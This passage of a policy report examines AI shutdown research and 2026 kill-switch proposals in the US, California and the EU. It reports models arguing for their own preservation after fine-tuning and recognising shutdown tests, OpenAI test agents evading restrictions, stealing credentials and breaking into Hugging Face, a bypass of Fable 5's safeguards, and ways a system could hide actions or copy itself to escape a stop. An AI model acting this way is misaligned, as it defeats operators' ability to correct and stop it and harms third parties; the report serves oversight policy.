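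*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites experiments in which models acted to preserve another model. In the paper's own experiment, a small model chose between keeping a system running and stopping it. The paper cautions that choosing to keep the system running does not prove the model has any motive to survive.

Training can produce the behaviour directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from examples in which an AI explained why its continued operation mattered. The researchers tested them in 36 new scenarios about shutdown and replacement, using conversations of up to eight turns. In one, the model argued clearly for its own preservation but neither refused nor deceived anyone. Since a few examples can have this effect, developers should check their training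 data for such text. The result also makes it less likely that all language models have a fixed tendency towards self-preservation, as do the large differences between companies' models in Palisade's study.

All these results come from artificial situations, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Lee and colleagues note that audits of Claude Mythos found signs that the model recognised shutdown scenarios as tests without saying so. A model might behave better when it detects a test, or it might treat an obviously fictional blackmail plot as a story to complete, so the results could understate or overstate how much models resist shutdown. Real incidents avoid this problem but are rare. In the July break-in, as far as OpenAI's report shows, the agents did not try to block the shutdown.

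### Stopping a system that doesn't cooperate

Thornley contrasts powerful agents with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people can switch it off, and it can't prevent them from doing so, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. An external governor is meant to put a much more capable AI system in the same position by keeping the switch out of its reach.

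Such a device can stop a system and keep it stopped without the system's cooperation, but somebody still has to decide to use it. Conitzer points out that people have to judge correctly that a system should stop, and then be willing to give up its benefits. A system could hide what it was doing or persuade its operators that all was well, and then even the best switch would go unused. It might also start copies or hire helpers before anyone acted. An outside governor can largely replace the willingness to stop that Soares and colleagues wanted in a system, but it can't replace the honesty they also wanted.

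A well-trained system and an outside stop can also back each other up, like a reactor's two shutdown systems. If an agent ignores a stop command 2 per cent of the time, the outside stop fails 1 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 5,000 cases. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the agent misunderstood the command, as the DeepMind researchers' results suggest, but not if it is deliberately avoiding shutdown, because it will then look for a way around the outside stop too.

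## Who should have the power to order a shutdown?

Someone has to decide whether to use an off switch, even one that no AI system can tamper with. No American law yet assigns that decision for the most powerful models. Proposals from 2026 would give it to a federal official, state officials or the developer. The European Union (EU) gives it to the people who supervise certain AI systems in use. When the US government took two models offline in June 2026, it used a law written for another purpose.

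### How an export rule took Fable 5 offline

The directive Anthropic received on 12 June came from Commerce Department export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With those bypassed, the model could find security weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

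Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. American rules generally count sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export, which is probably why the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans lost access only because Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The restriction was poorly matched to the danger, because an American could have used the same bypass and most of the foreign customers who lost access presumably had no interest in it. Disabling the risky capability, or suspending the accounts of customers who tried to use it, would have targeted the danger more directly.

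The Commerce Department lifted the controls later in June and Anthropic restored the models, so the suspension lasted at most 18 days. It showed that the government can already take a hosted model offline, and that an order aimed at some users can easily stop the service for everyone.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill places duties on companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days to write the detailed rules and would update them every year.

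Each company would have to keep the four abilities mentioned earlier, which range from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system. The bill is less firm about gradual measures, such as throttling or moving customers to a backup. Under the text from the US House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to "consider" requiring them. This is a weakness, because an emergency order has to be proportionate to the incident, and a company can respond proportionately only if it has already built the milder measures.

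An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The company reports an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
3. The Secretary orders the company to act. The company preserves its records and model weights, warns users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
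4. The department checks compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the silence as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for a first answer. The bill sets no deadline for the court and does not mention whether the court could suspend the order in the meantime, though appeals courts normally can.

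A company that broke the Act's rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. The higher penalty would be severe for a company near the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its system, or about $55 million a day, might prefer to pay the fine. However, the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

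The Act excuses a "technical defect" that causes a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form or a faulty log, but read literally, it could also excuse an off switch that failed during an emergency if the company repaired it in that time. The Act also doesn't require drills, so the first shutdown order might be the first full test of the switch. The department could require drills in its rules, and it should, because untested protections on turbines often turned out to be stuck.

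### Would the Hugging Face break-in have counted?

The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

- An interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

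In July, OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, took over internal systems and broke into another company. That fits the description of a loss-of-control scenario well. But the agents were being tested at the time, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem but does not resolve it. The exclusion may have ended when the agents left the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers the whole evaluation, including its unexpected effects. OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

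The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and might test less if they had to report every instance. Congress could still serve that purpose by excluding only what happens on systems that the tester owns or has permission to test.

Second, the Act may not cover some of the agents, because they ran on a model OpenAI had not released. The Act covers companies that make "such technology" available to others and earned the required revenue from it in the previous calendar year. If the phrase refers to one particular model, an unreleased model is outside the Act, and so is every new model until at least the January after its release. If it refers to all of a company's large AI systems together, the Act covers the leading developers from the start. The second reading makes more sense, but the bill should define the phrase that way.

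The June episode would probably not have qualified either. The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred, but the government was worried that somebody might use the bypass. The Amazon researchers' discovery would probably count as testing. Congressman Ted Lieu's office nevertheless says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". It would do so by making companies build better controls.

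### Open-weight models

Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once its developer has published it. He did not rule out adding them to an alert system later.

The text is less clear than Lieu's summary. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting an expensive open-weight model seems to meet every condition in the definition. It could stop its own service on request, but everyone else's copies of the model would keep running. When the department updates the definitions, it also has to consider how developers make their weights available, so it might extend the rules to some publishers of open-weight models.

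The cost threshold leaves out smaller models, including some with fewer than 30 billion parameters that have copied themselves between computers in tests. It will also leave out increasingly capable models as computing becomes more efficient. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year, a model that costs $120 million today would cost $30 million in two years. The annual updates will correct for this only if the department lowers the threshold.

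Leaving out open-weight models accurately reflects the limits of a shutdown order, but it means the Act would do nothing about the models that are hardest to stop. A government has to act on those models before the developer publishes the weights.

### Leaving the decision to the developer or the user

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch, but Anews reports that companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. This avoids the risk of officials misusing the power. The developer also knows its system best and can act without waiting for an official to understand the problem.

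The developer loses money when it stops a service, and other people may suffer most of the harm if the service keeps running. OpenAI's decision in June to let a test continue shows that a company can also misjudge the risk without any obvious financial motive. Lawsuits could make developers more cautious. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

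Kennedy said his bill applies to anyone who wants "to sell an advanced AI model" in the United States. If the bill's text matches that description, companies would not need a switch for models they only test or use internally, even though such a model was involved in July's break-in.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the decision to people even closer to the system. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and judging whether someone can have a loan. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

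A stop button on a single AI system resembles a factory emergency stop, because a nearby person can act at once and only that system is affected. A bank employee could halt a loan-scoring program without affecting anyone else who used the same underlying model. That limit means the button would do little about a dangerous general-purpose model with thousands of business customers. A separate part of the EU AI Act, Article 93, lets the European Commission ask the provider of such a model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

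### California's change of mind

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, two years before the federal bills. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" in place before they started training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version that the developer controlled, but not copies that others controlled.

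The developer would have decided when to shut down, but would have had to write down the conditions beforehand. This usefully adds to Kennedy's approach, because staff who have agreed on a rule in advance can less easily justify ignoring it. According to the California Legislature's summary, an independent auditor would also have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In 2025 he signed a compromise, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that developers must report only serious cases, such as those involving deaths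 or injuries, and that supporters of stricter rules want the requirement to cover incidents like the recent hackings.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider the idea he had vetoed. His order asked whether a switch was feasible but did not require one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, was due on 16 November. Random Length News reports that the governor released it on 18 November.

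The report recommends a power that goes further than SB 1047. State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened.

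The developer would still have the first duty to act. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account of the report, says the state would intervene only in exceptional cases, when the company could not or would not contain the danger. Companies would prepare procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. According to the report, however, models already running on other people's servers would be hard to disable.

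Of the American proposals, California's best addresses the faults that the July break-in exposed. It covers training and agents, requires tests, and lets officials act before harm happens. Cloud providers could also carry out part of a shutdown if the developer failed to. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objects that the federal Act would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. This objection applies less to California's proposal, because a cloud provider has less to gain from keeping one customer's model running.

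| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a stop | What has to stop | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Inference, user access, particular accounts or the whole system | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Any "advanced AI model" on sale in the United States | Nobody, as there is no government order |
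| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The company | Conditions the company set beforehand | Training and every copy the company controls | An auditor checks compliance once a year |
| California's 2026 report | State officials, if the company fails to act | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Training, agents and access | A court, which can suspend the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | That person's own judgement | One high-risk system | The article names nobody |

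### The danger of abuse

A government that can switch off an AI service could use that power to punish a company for criticising it, help a competitor, or silence users. Egypt and Iran shut down the Internet during protests, and a government could do the same to an AI service that millions of people use to write and find information.

The AI Kill Switch Act limits the Secretary by requiring an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But the definition of an incident is so broad that a Secretary who wanted a pretext could easily find one. A loss-of-control scenario needs no minimum amount of harm, so an agent that spends an afternoon on the wrong task could technically qualify.

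The Act's power over individual accounts has also received too little attention. After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend users whom the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. Only the company could appeal, so a newspaper or campaign group that lost its account would depend on the company to do so, as would a hospital that relied on a suspended model.

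Information that companies give the department would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. This would protect trade secrets and details of security weaknesses but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether an order was justified. Congress could require the department to publish a short explanation of every order, leaving out the sensitive details.

The first appeal goes to the same Secretary who issued the order, so independent review starts only in the appeals court. A developer in California, by contrast, could ask a court for a temporary suspension straight away. A better federal law would give affected users a way to object and require a judge to review every order within a few days.

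### Delay

A government order will usually be slower than a company's own decision. In the July break-in, agents shared stolen credentials within half an hour of first taking data, and no official could have gathered evidence, consulted two other departments and written an order in that time. A government power is mainly useful for forcing a company to shut down a system when it refuses to, or for keeping the system off when the company wants to restart it.

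Officials cannot act on an incident they have not heard of, so the reporting deadline matters nearly as much as the power to order a shutdown. OpenAI's staff discovered the agents' message board on 27 June. If that discovery had been reportable, a 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 12 July, when the break-in at Hugging Face was already under way. California's experts recommend a 48-hour limit, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would have required a report by 29 June, 12 days before the break-in began. The limit would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe, according to Al Bayan.

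A fast report helps only if the company recognises the incident and describes it candidly. Independent auditors inside the company could be a second source of information. But Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations that investigated the July break-in, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The California report therefore suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

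### Error

Officials who act early will sometimes be wrong, and how much certainty they need depends on how long the shutdown lasts. Suppose that stopping a widely used model costs its customers $200 million a day, that the feared disaster would cause $100 billion of harm, and that a shutdown has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. None of these figures is an estimate. If p is the probability that the danger is real, a shutdown of d days is worthwhile when:

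p × 0.5 × $100 billion > d × $200 million

p > 0.4% × d

A one-day shutdown is then worthwhile if the danger is at least 0.4 per cent likely to be real. A week requires 2.8 per cent, and 30 days require 12 per cent. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short pause while people investigate, but not an open-ended one.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order. Senator Joe Lieberman's 2010 cybersecurity bill was better in this respect because it limited emergency measures to 30 days. An AI order could start with a much shorter limit, perhaps three days, and the government could be required to present stronger evidence each time it renewed the order. California requires an order to be lifted once the danger has passed, which serves the same purpose but leaves officials to judge when that has happened.

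A short limit can also be a problem, because a three-day order could expire too soon if investigators need two weeks to find every program that a dangerous agent has left behind. The government would have to be able to renew the order, and if it requested renewal in time, the developer would have to keep the model off until a judge decided.

### Conflicts between governments

A hosted model usually serves customers in many countries, so an order from one government can end access for all those customers. Foreign customers of Fable 5 lost access because of a decision by a government they had not elected, and they had no formal way to challenge that decision.

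Mistaken shutdowns become more frequent as more authorities gain the power to order a shutdown. If each authority wrongly stops a model once every 20 years, ten authorities acting separately will wrongly stop it about once every two years. Requiring them all to agree would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would also let one reluctant government block a necessary shutdown. A reasonable compromise is to let each government cut off the service within its own territory, and to reserve a worldwide stop for the developer's home government or for several governments acting together. Developers would then need to separate users by location, which is easier than checking their nationality but still imperfect.

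Even within the United States, several authorities could soon have overlapping powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Internal use would include models under test, so this power would suit a case like the July break-in better than the power in the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills, two departments could give the same company different instructions.

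The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's account of those limits does not mention emergency shutdowns. So California might be able to keep a power to stop a dangerous model but lose the reports and audits that would help it decide when to use that power. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

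### Where the proposals stand

None of the American proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he would have to introduce the bill again, but he will be in a stronger position because Democrats won control of both chambers in November and have elected him to their House leadership.

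Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring a switch, though he opposes a moratorium on AI development. "If it goes rogue, you can stop it," he said in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

Kennedy's bill has been stalled since Senator Rand Paul objected to it on 16 September. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Paul called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. Kennedy blamed a lack of interest among Republican senators. The day before Paul's objection, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

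States may act sooner. California's recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Oregon is taking a narrower approach, which needs no general power over developers. In September its governor ordered state officials to draw up safeguards for the AI systems the state buys, and to consider a kill switch for some of them.
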